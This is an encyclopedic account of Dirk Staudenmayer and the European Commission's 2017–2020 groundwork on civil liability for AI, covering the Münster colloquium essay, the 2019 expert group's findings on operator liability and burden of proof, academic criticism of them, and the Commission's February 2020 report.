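# Dirk Staudenmayer and the European Commission's 2019–2020 groundwork on liability for AI

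## The liability question in 2017–2018 and Staudenmayer's first account of the options

Dirk Staudenmayer is a lawyer and an official of the European Commission, the institution that proposes EU legislation. From 2018 to 2020, when the Commission was studying who should pay when artificial intelligence causes harm and what a victim should have to prove, he headed the contract law unit in its Directorate-General for Justice and Consumers (DG JUST). According to the Zentrum für Europäisches Wirtschaftsrecht's *Digitalisation of Justice* (2025), its notice for a June 2025 lecture at the University of Bonn, he has worked at the Commission since 1994 and led the contract law unit for over a decade. Since March 2023 he has headed DG JUST's unit for digital transition and judicial training. Principles for Data Economy's *Dirk Staudenmayer*, an undated biography from his time in the contract law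 post, describes him as an honorary professor at the University of Münster who publishes on European contract, consumer and IT law. He had earlier run a Commission unit for financial services and redress.

Staudenmayer's views are of interest mainly because he worked at the Commission. He wrote about the options for AI liability before the Commission had chosen among them, and in 2020 he explained the findings of its outside experts to the European Parliament. He and two Münster law professors set out the options in their introduction to the conference volume *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and the Internet of Things* (Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer, 2019). Their opening footnote describes the text as their personal opinion, in no way binding on the Commission. Because the introduction carries all three names and doesn't indicate who wrote which parts, no sentence in it can be attributed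 to Staudenmayer alone.

### One accident, three claims

Civil liability is the duty to compensate someone for harm. Most of the AI debate concerns harm between people who have no contract with each other, as in a road accident. In a February 2020 report, the European Commission used a car accident to show how one victim can have claims against three different people.

The driver is typically liable only for fault, so the victim must show that the driver acted intentionally or carelessly and that this caused the damage. The owner is usually strictly liable for the danger that a car brings onto the road, whether or not anyone was at fault, so the victim need prove only the damage and its cause. If the car had a defect, the victim can also sue the producer. The producer's liability is also strict, in that it doesn't depend on carelessness, but the victim must prove the defect.

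In practice, the outcome of a claim often depends on who bears the burden of proof, the duty to prove a fact in court. If the fact stays unproved, that party loses on the point. Without evidence that a driver was careless, the claim against him fails even if he was, while the claim against the owner can still succeed. Some national laws soften the fault rule with a rebuttable presumption, a fact that the court takes as true unless the other side disproves it. The European Commission's *Liability for emerging digital technologies* (2018), a staff working paper, gives the example of the Italian rule on dangerous activities, under which the person carrying on the activity is liable unless he proves that he took all appropriate measures to avoid the damage.

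Because motor insurance is compulsory, most victims don't have to choose. The insurer pays them and can try to recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the accident.

If a car has no driver, there is no obvious person to sue for fault. The claim against the owner is largely unchanged, while the claim against the producer depends on finding a defect in a machine that few outsiders can inspect. For many other devices, the owner has no strict liability like that of a car owner. The Commission's staff imagined a smart home in which an application switches off a smoke detector to save energy, and a fire then spreads to the house next door. To recover anything, the neighbour would have to prove that the home owner did something wrong or that a device was defective. The detector, the thermostat, the application and the internet connection might all come from different firms.

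### What EU law covered and what it left alone

Of the three claims, only the one against the producer rested on common European liability rules, set out in the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985), known as the Product Liability Directive. Under Article 4, the injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. A product is defective when it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, considering among other things its presentation, its reasonably expected use and the time when the producer put it into circulation. The directive defines "product" as movable things and expressly includes electricity, but it does not mention software.

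Victims could recover for death and personal injury, and for damage above 500 ECU, the unit of account that preceded the euro, to property in private use. Their rights ended ten years after the producer put the product into circulation. A producer could also avoid liability by proving one of several defences. The development risk defence, which became important for AI, applied when the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time of circulation did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

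Member states kept some choices under this scheme. They could abolish the development risk defence, or cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect, provided the cap was at least 70 million ECU. National law still governed compensation for pain and suffering, as well as a victim's other routes to compensation, whether in contract, in fault or under special regimes such as those for motor vehicles and aircraft. The EU's Court of Justice had held that the directive does not govern the liability of service providers. According to the European Commission's staff paper, supplying data to a connected device could count as a service, so harm from wrong data might fall outside the product rules.

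As a result, EU law harmonised claims against the makers of defective products, but claims against the people who owned or operated things depended on national laws that varied between member states.

### From the data economy to an AI strategy

Lohsse and colleagues date the start of the EU discussion to January 2017, when the Commission published a communication on the European data economy. The Commission suggested that liability for connected and autonomous systems could fall on the businesses that create a major risk for others, or on those best placed to limit that risk. Either approach could be combined with voluntary or compulsory insurance.

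A month later, the European Parliament went much further in its resolution of 16 February, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). Parliament considered that the traditional rules would not suffice once a robot can take autonomous decisions, because they would not identify who must pay. It asked the Commission to evaluate in depth whether strict liability or a "risk management" approach (liability for the person able to minimise the risk) should apply, and then to propose a directive. It also asked the Commission to study, among other possible solutions, compulsory insurance, compensation funds and, in the long run, a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. At least for the present, however, Parliament held that responsibility must lie with a human.

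In May 2017 the Commission announced that it would consider whether the law needed adapting. In October the European Council (2017), which brings together the heads of state or government, invited the Commission to put forward a European approach to AI by early 2018. Lohsse and colleagues consider this request particularly important because of its political weight. However, it does not mention liability, so it helps explain the timing of the AI strategy more than the inclusion of civil liability in it.

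The European Commission's strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, followed on 25 April 2018. In it, the Commission promised two documents by mid-2019: guidance on interpreting the Product Liability Directive, and a report on gaps in the liability and safety rules for AI, robotics and the Internet of Things (everyday objects connected to the internet).

The staff paper on liability came out the same day. It sets out the analysis of the Commission's departments and states that it does not commit the Commission politically. The staff described the existing framework as stable and thought the directive had coped adequately so far with embedded software. They were much less sure about autonomy. They compared a self-directing machine to an animal, whose keeper is often liable because animals are unpredictable. They also considered an analogy with buildings. In some countries, the owner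 of a building can avoid liability by showing that they maintained it with reasonable care, so perhaps the owner of a robot could do so by following the instructions and installing the updates. But a robot might still cause damage after impeccable care, and the staff asked what its owner could then have done to prevent it. They left this question, with many others, to a new Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, half of which was to examine the directive and the other half the liability system as a whole.

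### The Münster colloquium and the essay

Staudenmayer had by then taken the subject to an academic audience. The University of Münster's programme, *Liability for Robotics and in the Internet of Things* (2018), lists him as co-organiser, with Sebastian Lohsse and Reiner Schulze, of a colloquium on 12 and 13 April 2018. He was scheduled to give an opening talk on the discussions at EU level and to chair the closing panel. Also listed for that panel was Mady Delvaux-Stehres, the MEP who had steered the robotics resolution through Parliament. Nearly all the other speakers were law professors.

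The essay came out of that meeting, and the three authors completed it after the Commission published its strategy. They attribute the main risks to two features of the technology. Self-learning systems may act in ways nobody can predict, and networks of connected devices involve so many parties that the cause of an accident may be impossible to establish. They argue that businesses need to know which risks they carry and must insure, and that users will not accept the technology without fast and fair compensation.

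Staudenmayer and his co-authors call it "far from sure" that strict liability suits the risks of AI at all, or that it would secure legal certainty and the economic gains. They recount how legislators introduced liability regardless of fault after steam trains threw sparks into fields and forests, and later did the same for cars, aeroplanes and nuclear power stations. They think it would be too simple to add AI to this list. Someone has to bear the cost, and the wrong choice could discourage producers from making smart products and users from buying them.

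They are firmer on who should legislate, and favour the EU. They think purely national rules fit badly with data and goods that cross borders, and that differences between those rules would themselves become barriers to trade. Their example is Amazon's Echo Dot loudspeaker, the site's best-selling product over the previous Christmas season. Global conventions would be best in principle, but they considered them unrealistic while China was aiming for world leadership in AI by 2030 and the United States saw only a minimal role for government as regulator. The argument is one of policy and convenience, and it is stronger for goods sold across the single market than for, say, a hospital robot that stays in one building.

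EU legislators could then impose liability on the producer, on the operator or user, or on both. For producers, the obvious course was to build on the 1985 directive, though its concepts predated the digital economy. The account raises the question of whether a programmer would be liable for a coding mistake that makes a connected device cause damage, or whether the directive's restriction to movables would rule that out. If the directive could not be interpreted broadly enough, the legislator would have to consider amending it.

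After doubting strict liability, the essay argues for it in the case of operators. The authors observe that many risks depend on how and how much people use an AI system and can hardly be traced to a defect. Lawyers generally accept that a car needs both product liability and the strict liability of whoever operates it, and the authors see no reason in principle to treat a driverless car differently. The risk also changes after the car leaves the factory, because a self-driving car relies on outside services for road, traffic and weather information, and its own software may keep changing as it learns.

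Lohsse and colleagues find it "highly doubtful" that an operator should be excused because he could not have foreseen what a self-learning "black box" would do. In their view, he created the increased risk by continuously running the system, and he benefited from it. This is the usual justification for strict liability, and it works well there because strict liability does not depend on foresight. It does little for a victim who has only a fault claim, because it is hard to call someone careless about behaviour that nobody could have predicted.

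Strict liability also does not settle who finally bears the loss. The Commission's staff thought that an operator with no means of controlling the system should be able to recover from the producer if the producer was at fault. But the operator would then have to prove a defect and its causal link to the damage, which strict liability had spared the victim from having to do.

The doubt and the argument are compatible if the doubt is about strict liability as a single answer for everything containing AI, and the argument is about machines whose operation endangers other people. The authors do not quite say this, but their discussion of how to draft such a rule suggests it.

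One drafting option was a general clause making operators or users of AI strictly liable wherever the system creates a special risk. It could cover new dangers as they arose and would help courts apply the law uniformly. But the necessary degree of risk is hard to define precisely, and a loose clause might cover every use of AI in a smartphone. It was also unclear whether the law should start from "artificial intelligence" or from "autonomous systems", and how it would define either. Another option was sector rules, modelled on those for road traffic or medical products, which could draw on experience and fit the surrounding law better. They would take longer, because legislators must evaluate each risk, debate it and pass a statute, by which time the technology will have changed.

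The conditions of a claim were just as open. One question was whether a producer or operator should escape liability by showing that he had respected every safety standard and downloaded every update and, if so, what benchmark should apply to a system that develops undesirable behaviour only after its sale. Another was whether the victim should have to prove a defect or wrongful conduct, or whether the damage alone would be enough. The authors link these questions to the burden of proof but do not resolve them.

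Lohsse and colleagues treat financial limits mainly as a matter of insurability. A threshold would keep out small claims, and a cap would exclude damage above a fixed amount. Neither idea was new, since the 1985 directive already had a threshold for property damage and let member states set a cap. A cap only for harm done by AI would have been harder to defend politically. The European Parliament had insisted that, outside cases of property damage, victims should not recover less because a non-human agent had harmed them. It was also willing, however, to have the Commission study limited liability for those who paid into a compensation fund. Lohsse and colleagues think strict liability for mobile autonomous systems, from self-driving cars to devices in medical care, will "probably not survive" without adequate insurance, whether voluntary or mandatory.

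The authors begin by asking whether the digital age needs completely new answers and conclude that it probably does not. They expect a careful readjustment of existing concepts to be enough. They list fault liability, strict liability in certain sectors, product liability, vicarious liability (liability for the acts of another, such as an employee), compulsory insurance and compensation funds, but not electronic personality. Because no single concept would be sufficient, they favour combining several in layers that differ by sector.

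They base this conclusion on the discussions at the colloquium. It is therefore the considered judgement of a group of private lawyers, made when, as the European Commission's staff noted, the technology had not yet been rolled out on a mass scale and there were no specific court decisions to learn from. They left others to work out which sectors should have strict liability and how the layers should fit together.

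## The expert group and its 2019 report

The Commission set up the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies in March 2018 with two "formations". According to *The European Commission has launched a call for experts for a group*, a notice from the European car-parts industry association CLEPA, the Commission's industry department (DG GROW) managed the Product Liability Directive formation alone. It managed the New Technologies Formation with DG CNECT, the digital policy department, and Staudenmayer's DG JUST.

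The Product Liability Formation first met on 8 June 2018. The law firm Freshfields, which took part, described the early discussions in *Commission expert group discusses reform of the EU Product Liability Directive*. Representatives of governments and organisations and private experts debated whether producers should keep the development risk defence and whether consumers needed help with proof. Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor who sat in the New Technologies Formation, later recalled that stakeholders largely dominated the Product Liability Formation, while her own formation consisted mainly of academics. She writes in a chapter of Voeneky, Kellmeyer and colleagues' *Responsible AI Liability Schemes* (2022) that only her formation published an official report. From here on, "the expert group" means the New Technologies Formation.

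The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies set out its findings in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019). The Commission had asked whether existing liability rules still gave investors enough stability and users enough confidence to encourage the use of new technologies. The experts could recommend changes beyond existing EU and national instruments, but only to non-contractual liability. Safety rules and technical standards were outside their mandate.

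The expert group met ten times between June 2018 and May 2019. With the help of technical specialists, it examined autonomous cars, smart homes, blockchain, autonomous healthcare applications, drones, and algorithmic decisions in finance and other sectors. The European Law Institute's *Wendehorst at the EC Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies* (2019) reports that by early 2019 the group was discussing draft reports on single topics such as insurance, cybersecurity and redress. In March, a drafting committee that included Wendehorst presented the structure of the final text, according to the institute's *ELI President Contributes to the Output of the European Commission’s Expert Group* (2019).

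The report came out on 21 November 2019, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. Its opening page states that it reflects only its authors' views. Eurosmart's *Liability for Artificial Intelligence* records that Staudenmayer repeated this point to the European Parliament in January 2020. Staudenmayer is not among the 16 members named in the annex. One of those members, Bernhard A. Koch, had written a chapter for the Münster conference volume.

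### Who should be liable

The expert group found that national laws already gave victims of new technologies at least basic protection, but that legislators had written those laws with human conduct and single causes in mind. The experts listed seven features that make these laws harder to apply: complexity, opacity, openness to later changes, autonomy, limited predictability, dependence on data and vulnerability to attack (findings 1 and 2). They repeatedly applied a test of "functional equivalence", under which a victim should not receive less because a machine did what a person or a conventional tool used to do (finding 3). No single solution could achieve this across all technologies, so they kept fault, strict and product liability side by side (findings 4 to 6). Where contracts or other compensation schemes already protected victims, they saw less need for change (finding 7).

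Under finding 9, strict liability suits technology that people operate outside private settings and that may typically cause significant harm. The experts did not think novelty alone justified it. They argued that similar dangers should be treated alike, and a pedestrian hit by a heavy drone has faced much the same kind of danger as one hit by a car. How significant the harm is depends on both its likely frequency and its severity. For the time being, they had in mind things that move in public spaces above some minimum weight and speed, such as vehicles, drones, and delivery or cleaning robots. Smart home appliances would typically not qualify. They also doubted that strict liability suited stationary surgical and industrial robots, which endanger few people, and those people can usually rely on a contract with the hospital or on workers' compensation. But if a transport robot leaves its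 factory and runs into a passer-by, they thought the passer-by should not have to prove fault.

The experts discussed at length who should bear this liability. The argument for the producer was that most accidents with self-driving cars will come from malfunctioning technology, which the producer can prevent most cheaply. But the owner still decides when, where and why to use the car, and would pay for the producer's insurance through the purchase price anyway. The experts settled on the "operator", the person who controls the risk of running a technology and benefits from running it (finding 10). The choice between producer and operator came up again in the EU debates after 2020.

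A machine can have two operators. Someone who owns a self-driving car and sends it on errands is its frontend operator. The firm that keeps updating its maps and software, and decides what maintenance it needs, is the backend operator. Finding 11 places strict liability on whichever of them has more control over the risk. The experts did not use benefit to choose between them, because it is often too hard to measure. They expected the frontend operator to have more control in most cases, but less as machines come to depend on remote services.

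The expert group wrote that legislators would ideally settle in advance who is liable. For the most highly automated cars, the law could hold liable the provider who runs the system and registers the vehicle, and the provider would include its insurance costs in its fees. Otherwise, a victim would have to work out, as an outsider, which of two parties had more control over the machine.

Legislators would also have to revise some defences (finding 12). Certain traffic laws presuppose a driver or excuse an unavoidable event, which makes little sense when the person in the car is effectively a passenger.

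Findings 13 and 14 would extend the producer's liability beyond the 1985 directive to digital products and components, and to defects that appear after sale, as long as the producer still controls the updates. The producer would be liable whether it supplied a bad update or failed to supply a necessary one. Under Finding 14, a development risk defence "should not apply", but the reasons given justify removing it only where it was predictable that unforeseen developments might occur. That will nearly always be true of a self-learning product, so the difference matters mainly for simpler devices.

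Fault liability still covers everything else, with more specific duties. Operators must choose a suitable system, monitor it and maintain it (finding 16). A retailer that keeps flying delivery drones through a storm that was forecast is at fault if one falls on somebody, whether or not strict liability also applies. Producers must design and describe their products so that operators can meet these duties, and must keep monitoring the products after sale (finding 17).

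This leaves cases in which nobody was careless and strict liability does not apply. The expert group imagined a surgical robot that unforeseeably injures a patient even though the hospital took every possible care. Findings 18 and 19 treat the robot like a human helper. If the hospital would be liable for a surgeon's mistake, it should be liable for the robot's. For example, a cut twice as long as a human surgeon would have made counts as a mistake. Once robots do better than surgeons, the robot is judged against comparable robots on the market. The experts thought this the most convincing benchmark but did not reach a final conclusion.

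Their proposal would also produce different results across countries, because it ties the operator's liability to national rules on helpers. Under German tort law, an employer can avoid liability by showing that he selected and supervised the helper carefully. The experts wrote that the careful hospital should be liable "in any case", but that conclusion does not follow where such a rule applies.

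The experts saw no need to give machines legal personality so that they could be held liable themselves (finding 8). A robot can pay compensation only if someone gives it money or buys it insurance. If that money is too little, victims will seek compensation from the people behind the robot, and if it is enough, legal personality has made no real difference. The experts were considering only liability, and took no position on other questions, such as whether an AI could sit on a company board.

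The expert group was also cautious about damage to data. Finding 32 allows claims based on a contract, a property right, the breach of a criminal or other protective rule, or intent to cause harm. A general ban on altering data that others control would have created excessive liability, since everyone constantly alters such data.

### What the victim has to prove

The expert group concluded that victims should generally still have to prove what caused their harm (finding 25). How hard this is varies by country, because common law courts ask whether a fact is more likely than not, whereas most continental courts traditionally require something close to certainty. The group proposed several ways to help victims.

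| Finding | When it applies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | Log data are missing, or the victim cannot get reasonable access to them | A rebuttable presumption that the data would have proved the condition of liability in question |
| 24 | The defendant broke a safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The defendant must disprove causation, fault or the defect |
| 26 | A balance of six factors favours the victim | The court may ease the proof of causation |
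| 15 | The technology caused the harm, but proving a defect would be disproportionately difficult or costly | The producer must prove that there was no defect |
| 27 | The technology caused the harm, but proving fault would be disproportionately difficult and costly | The defendant must prove that he was not at fault |
| 29 | Some element of a jointly supplied system caused the damage, but the victim cannot show which | All the potentially liable suppliers are liable for the whole damage |

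The presumption about missing data depends on a duty to record it. The experts said producers should have to build in logging where the information is typically essential for finding out what happened and recording it is proportionate (finding 20). The logging must also be lawful, particularly under data protection law (finding 21). Self-driving cars qualify because accidents are frequent and severe and a recorder adds little to the price, but a talking doll does not because its log would have to include a child's conversations. In the experts' example, two self-driving cars exchange radio signals to settle which should enter a lane first, and they collide. If one owner refuses to disclose her car's data, the court presumes that her car signalled the other to go first and then went first itself.

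For safety rules, the experts also considered the opposite approach, a presumption in favour of firms that complied. They rejected it because firms must react to new threats faster than any rulemaker can. In their example of non-compliance, someone hacks a home network in a way typical of insecure household devices, and the victim shows that her connected kettle fell short of a legal cybersecurity standard. The kettle's producer must then prove that the hacker got in through something else.

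The six factors for causation are the likelihood that the technology contributed to the harm, the likelihood that the cause lay within the same party's sphere, the presence of a known defect, how far anyone can trace the technology's processes afterwards, how accessible and comprehensible its data are, and the kind and degree of harm. Finding 26 does not weight them. The experts meant it as guidance and did not want to interfere with national procedure.

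Finding 29 covers systems with several suppliers. Suppose a smart alarm fails to alert the police during a burglary. The alarm, the smart home equipment and the software platform come from three firms, which have contracts on how the parts work together and how they are marketed. The homeowner can rule out the installer and external causes but cannot tell which of the three firms was responsible, so she may claim full damages from any of them. Under finding 30, whether a firm belongs to such a "commercial and technological unit" depends on joint marketing, technical interdependence and the exclusivity of the combination. An ordinary internet provider does not belong, because any other provider would have worked as well. The experts feared that without this rule, firms might split their systems into separate components to obscure the cause of an accident.

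### A delivery robot without a log

In one of the expert group's illustrations, a retailer's small delivery robot injures a pedestrian and nobody can establish why. The robot may have been defective from the start, the retailer may have missed an update, or an employee may have overloaded it. But a hacker may also have taken control, teenagers may have jumped on it, or a roof tile may have fallen.

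Suppose a court puts the probabilities of the first three explanations at 30, 25 and 15 per cent. None is more likely than not, so the pedestrian could not prove any of them separately. Together they add up to 70 per cent, and if the court attributes all three to the retailer, the retailer would have to prove that none of them caused the accident.

Suppose also that the robot kept no log, although the producer should have fitted a recorder, and that the law makes operators of such robots, here the retailer, strictly liable. If witnesses saw the robot run into the pedestrian, she can prove her injury and its cause without a presumption, and the retailer pays. If the parties dispute whether the robot or the roof tile hit her, the court presumes that the robot caused the injury, because a log would have shown what the robot did. The retailer then pays unless it can prove otherwise, perhaps with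 footage from a street camera.

In a country without strict liability for such robots, she would need to show fault. If the missing log would have recorded updates, the court presumes that the retailer failed to install the necessary update. The retailer can use its own maintenance records to rebut this.

Under finding 23, the retailer can recover from the producer who failed to fit the recorder, but only what it had to pay because of the presumption. If witnesses had already settled the matter, it recovers nothing under this finding. The retailer keeps the general right to recover from others who contributed to the risk, but it would ordinarily have to prove that the robot was defective. If the robot did keep a log and the retailer withheld it, the presumption still applies against the retailer, which has no claim against the producer under finding 23.

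The pedestrian can also sue the producer directly for a defect. If the retailer and the producer are both liable, she may demand the full sum from either, and they then divide it according to their shares (finding 31). Where the hardware, software and cloud services come from firms that form a unit, the retailer can collect their combined share from any one of them. If the pedestrian was partly responsible for the accident, the same grounds that make others liable apply to reducing her claim (finding 28).

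If the producer continuously runs the fleet from its own servers and has more control than the retailer, the producer is strictly liable instead, as backend operator. The retailer is then liable only on other grounds, such as its employee's carelessness in overloading the robot.

Victims cannot recover damages from a liable party that has no money, so the experts favoured compulsory insurance where harm is likely to be frequent or severe and operators are unlikely to be able to pay (finding 33). They warned that insurers might refuse to cover unfamiliar risks, in which case a duty to insure would keep the technology off the market. Where insurance is compulsory, a compensation fund should cover accidents with uninsured or unidentified technology (finding 34). The experts also suggested compensating people seriously injured by hackers through a scheme like those for victims of violent crime.

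### Bertolini and Episcopo's objections

The Italian private-law specialists Bertolini and Episcopo (2021), in *The Expert Group’s Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging*, accepted much of this analysis of existing law but disputed many of the remedies. They objected first that "artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies" covers everything from vacuum cleaners to trading software, and they doubted that anyone could define it well enough to attach legal consequences to it. They would have legislated separately for each class of application, as the EU had done for drones.

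The breadth came from the Commission's mandate, and the experts rejected a single solution. They proposed strict liability only for a fairly narrow group of machines. The objection is stronger against their rules of proof, because Findings 15 and 27 apply whenever "an emerging digital technology" has caused harm. A court would have to decide whether a particular kettle is an emerging digital technology before it could reverse the burden of proof.

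Bertolini and Episcopo also found the line between high and low risk circular, because the experts never specified how severe or frequent harm must be. Operators would learn which kind of liability applied to them only after an accident. This would be a serious defect in a statute that courts had to apply directly, but the experts were advising legislators, who could list the machines concerned. The experts explicitly asked for such precision about operators, but they gave no figures for weight, speed or expected damage to help draw up the list.

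The criticism of the distinction between private and public places is stronger. A smart home application can set a house on fire and kill guests who never agreed to the risk. The experts said only that such appliances are typically not "proper candidates" for strict liability. Bertolini and Episcopo also point out that the emphasis on moving objects neglects software for medical diagnosis or high-speed trading. The experts noted that losses caused by self-learning trading algorithms often go uncompensated, but strict liability as they described it typically covers only physical harm.

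On the rules of evidence, the critics expected producers to avoid the presumption by handing over the log. The victim would then need an engineer to interpret the data, which for a small claim would cost more than the claim was worth. The expert group had partly anticipated this. It said that the data should be in a readable format and that disproportionate cost can reverse the burden of proving a defect or fault even when the log exists. But the victim must prove causation before either reversal applies, and under finding 26 courts only "may" help with that, so a victim who cannot afford to have the log analysed might still lose on causation.

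Bertolini and Episcopo would instead have relieved the claimant of proving either the defect or the causal link, and let the producer or operator contest them. This would help victims more and be easier to apply uniformly, but firms would sometimes have to pay when their product had caused no harm, because they could not prove that it hadn't.

The critics made a similar point about the cost of proving a breach of safety rules. Proving that a device breaches a technical requirement can be as expensive as certifying it, and they thought that a proven breach should establish liability automatically. The kettle example shows why the experts did not go that far. An insecure kettle is a reason to suspect its producer, but the hacker may have used another device. The critics were right, however, that the phrase "safety rules" is ambiguous. The experts included rules adopted by the lawmaker and excluded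 mere technical standards that develop in practice. Harmonised standards, which private bodies write at the Commission's request and firms follow voluntarily, fit neither description neatly.

Finally, Bertolini and Episcopo wanted every victim to have one obvious defendant, and complained that operator liability adds parties to a dispute that already involves the producer. Finding 11 reduces the number of strictly liable operators to one, but the pedestrian in the delivery robot case may not know whether that is the retailer or a firm running the fleet from elsewhere. For some technologies, Bertolini and Episcopo thought a registered legal person with its own capital and insurance could serve as the single defendant. The experts' objection to electronic persons also applies here, since the people who supplied that capital could just as well insure themselves. Registration would at least let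 the victim find out whom to sue.

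## Staudenmayer before Parliament and the Commission's report of February 2020

On 9 January 2020, seven weeks after the expert group's report came out, Staudenmayer explained it to the European Parliament's legal affairs committee. The Parliament's *Proiect de ordine de zi* (2020), the Romanian version of the meeting's draft agenda, set aside 45 minutes for a presentation by the Commission but named no speaker. Eurosmart, an association of digital security companies that published a short account of the meeting and sent its members a longer one, identified him as the speaker. It attributed only a few remarks directly to him and mostly described the experts' recommendations in its own words, so any simplification may be Eurosmart's rather than his.

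Staudenmayer, a head of unit at the Commission, told the committee that the Commission still had no position on liability for AI. The new Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen, had promised an initiative on AI within her first 100 days, but the form of the initiative was still unclear in December 2019, according to Eurosmart's mailing *Experts’ report on AI*. Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, did not favour regulation. Margrethe Vestager, an executive vice-president, had said that the initiative could be a consultation paper.

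### High-risk and low-risk AI

Eurosmart reported that the experts recommended separating high-risk from low-risk applications. An application is high-risk if it is fully autonomous, exposes the public at large to a risk, and puts a legal interest of high value, such as people's lives, at stake. Driverless cars and drones typically qualify. The experts suggested strict liability with mandatory insurance for high-risk applications.

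Surgical devices fall outside this category because they endanger only the patient. The patient's life is an interest of high value, so these devices meet the second condition but fail the first. That makes sense if strict liability is meant for people who have no say in the risk, such as a passer-by near a drone, since a patient has usually agreed to the operation. But the patient may still face a machine whose behaviour nobody can explain. The experts had partly dealt with this by proposing to treat the robot like a human helper, which Eurosmart's account leaves out.

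The condition of full autonomy is narrower than the experts' own test in Finding 9, which does not require it. A heavy drone with a remote pilot can hurt a pedestrian as badly as one that flies itself. The reason for the condition may be that a pilot gives the victim somebody to sue for carelessness, but the victim would still have to prove the carelessness.

Most uses of AI, including smart homes, count as low-risk. Existing fault rules would still apply to them, with some help for victims on the burden of proof. Staudenmayer gave the example of an operator who breaks cybersecurity rules by failing to install a software update. That operator would have to prove that he was not at fault. If he had followed the rules, the victim would have to prove her claim as usual.

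The experts' version of this rule goes further, and under finding 24 the defendant may also have to disprove causation. The difference matters most when a hacker is involved. An operator who skipped a required update will often struggle to deny carelessness, so the dispute will be about whether the missing update let the hacker in. A presumption of fault does little for a victim who still has to prove causation herself.

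Staudenmayer also said that product safety rules would have to cover cybersecurity risks. This question was outside the experts' mandate, but the Commission had promised to examine those rules itself.

Eurosmart repeated the experts' objection to legal personality for AI systems, which was that somebody would still have to provide the money. The day before the meeting, Agence Europe's *Experts suggest that Commission should limit itself to 'adjustments' regarding liability* (2020) had said that the Commission might well ignore the previous Parliament's calls for this status. The Commission's report, six weeks later, left the idea out.

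### The safety half of the 2020 report

The European Commission's *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) came out on 19 February with a White Paper on AI. The Commission had promised it for mid-2019. It based the liability part on an evaluation of the Product Liability Directive, the work of the expert groups and contacts with stakeholders, and offered its ideas for discussion.

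The first half deals with product safety law, which tries to prevent accidents. Most of this law predates AI but applies to any technology. The Commission thought the law's concept of safety already covered cyber risks and lost connections, though the law generally set no specific mandatory requirements against cyber threats. One example of a cyber risk was a children's smartwatch reported by Iceland. The watch was harmless in itself, but its weak security could let a stranger track or contact the child. Germany had reported a car radio with security gaps that might give an attacker access to the car's control systems.

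A second difficulty was that producers assess a product's risks before sale, but the product may change afterwards. The Commission suggested a new assessment after important changes, as already happens with modified railway vehicles. It noted, however, that AI systems, especially in healthcare, normally stopped learning once their training ended. At that stage, in its view, autonomous behaviour did not mean that a product was performing tasks its developers had not foreseen.

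The Commission was firmer about mental health, which it thought the law should cover explicitly, for example where elderly people live with humanoid robots. It asked whether producers should face specific requirements to address faulty data, since a fruit-picking robot trained on poor data might injure someone. For opaque systems, it suggested making developers disclose design parameters and information about their datasets after an accident. It also thought rules might be needed for stand-alone software, such as an app that a user later downloads onto a device.

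Such rules can also help victims in court. According to the Commission, a product that fails to meet mandatory safety rules counts as defective under the Product Liability Directive. A new cybersecurity requirement would therefore make a defect easier for victims to prove, though they would still have to prove that it caused their damage.

### Equal protection

The liability half starts from the principle that victims of accidents involving AI should have no less protection than victims of accidents involving similar products and services without AI. This is close to the experts' test of functional equivalence. The Commission also had an economic reason for the principle, since people who don't expect to be compensated may refuse to use the technology.

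The principle of equal protection supports making proof easier more than it supports new strict liability. Someone hurt by an ordinary lawnmower usually has to prove fault or a defect, so equal protection for someone hurt by a self-driving lawnmower requires only that she has as good a chance of proving it. Most member states already had strict liability for cars, and the Commission pointed out that EU rules on compulsory motor insurance applied to autonomous vehicles too. The principle is harder to apply to a delivery robot, which could be compared with a van or with a courier on foot. Equal protection would give the victim a strict liability claim under the first comparison but only a fault claim under the second, where the case for strict liability would have to rest on the danger of the robot itself.

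The Commission largely accepted the experts' view of the problem but was much more reserved about their proposed solutions. It concluded that existing laws could in principle cope with the new technologies, but that the combined effect of the technologies' features might leave some victims without justified compensation. It added that the resulting allocation of costs could be "unfair or inefficient", a phrase that Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, had quoted from the experts' report in January.

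### Software and the date of circulation

The Product Liability Directive applies to products, and the European Commission was unsure which software counted as a product. Software that steers a physical product could count as part of it, but some stand-alone software was harder to classify because it might be a service. The Commission suggested clarifying the directive's scope, partly so that software developers could tell whether they were producers and therefore strictly liable. The experts had gone further and wanted producers of digital products to be liable for defects in them.

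The Commission also considered revisiting the term "putting into circulation". In the 1985 directive, the expected level of safety, the ten-year limit on claims and the development risk defence all depend on the date a product is put into circulation. A single date suits a product that stays the same better than a car whose software the producer rewrites every few months.

The date a product went into circulation also matters for what the Commission called the "later defect defence", which protects a producer if the defect did not exist at that time. If a security weakness emerges two years after sale, the producer could try to invoke this defence or the development risk defence. The Commission expected that producers might use these defences more often. They might also argue that a victim who had not installed a safety update was partly responsible, which would reduce her compensation.

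The Commission recognised that all this would make compensation harder to get, but it did not propose removing any defence, not even the development risk defence, which the experts had rejected. Revisiting the date on which a product is put into circulation could achieve part of the same result. If a major update counted as putting the product into circulation again, the producer could no longer avoid liability for a defect in the update by pointing to the date of the original sale. The Commission did not explain this. It asked only under what conditions self-learning features should prolong a producer's liability.

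### Questions about fault, strict liability and insurance

For claims against anyone other than the producer, the main difficulty was proof. A victim might have to pay an expert to make sense of the algorithm and the data, which could deter her from suing, and she might not get access to either without the cooperation of the person she wanted to sue. The Commission was also unsure what would count as fault when a person relies on an AI system that acts autonomously.

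The Commission asked for views on whether an EU initiative should ease or reverse the burden of proof that national rules impose for damage from AI. It cited the experts' idea of linking the burden to compliance with cybersecurity and other safety obligations. Its summary of that idea covered both fault and causation, unlike Eurosmart's version of the missed update.

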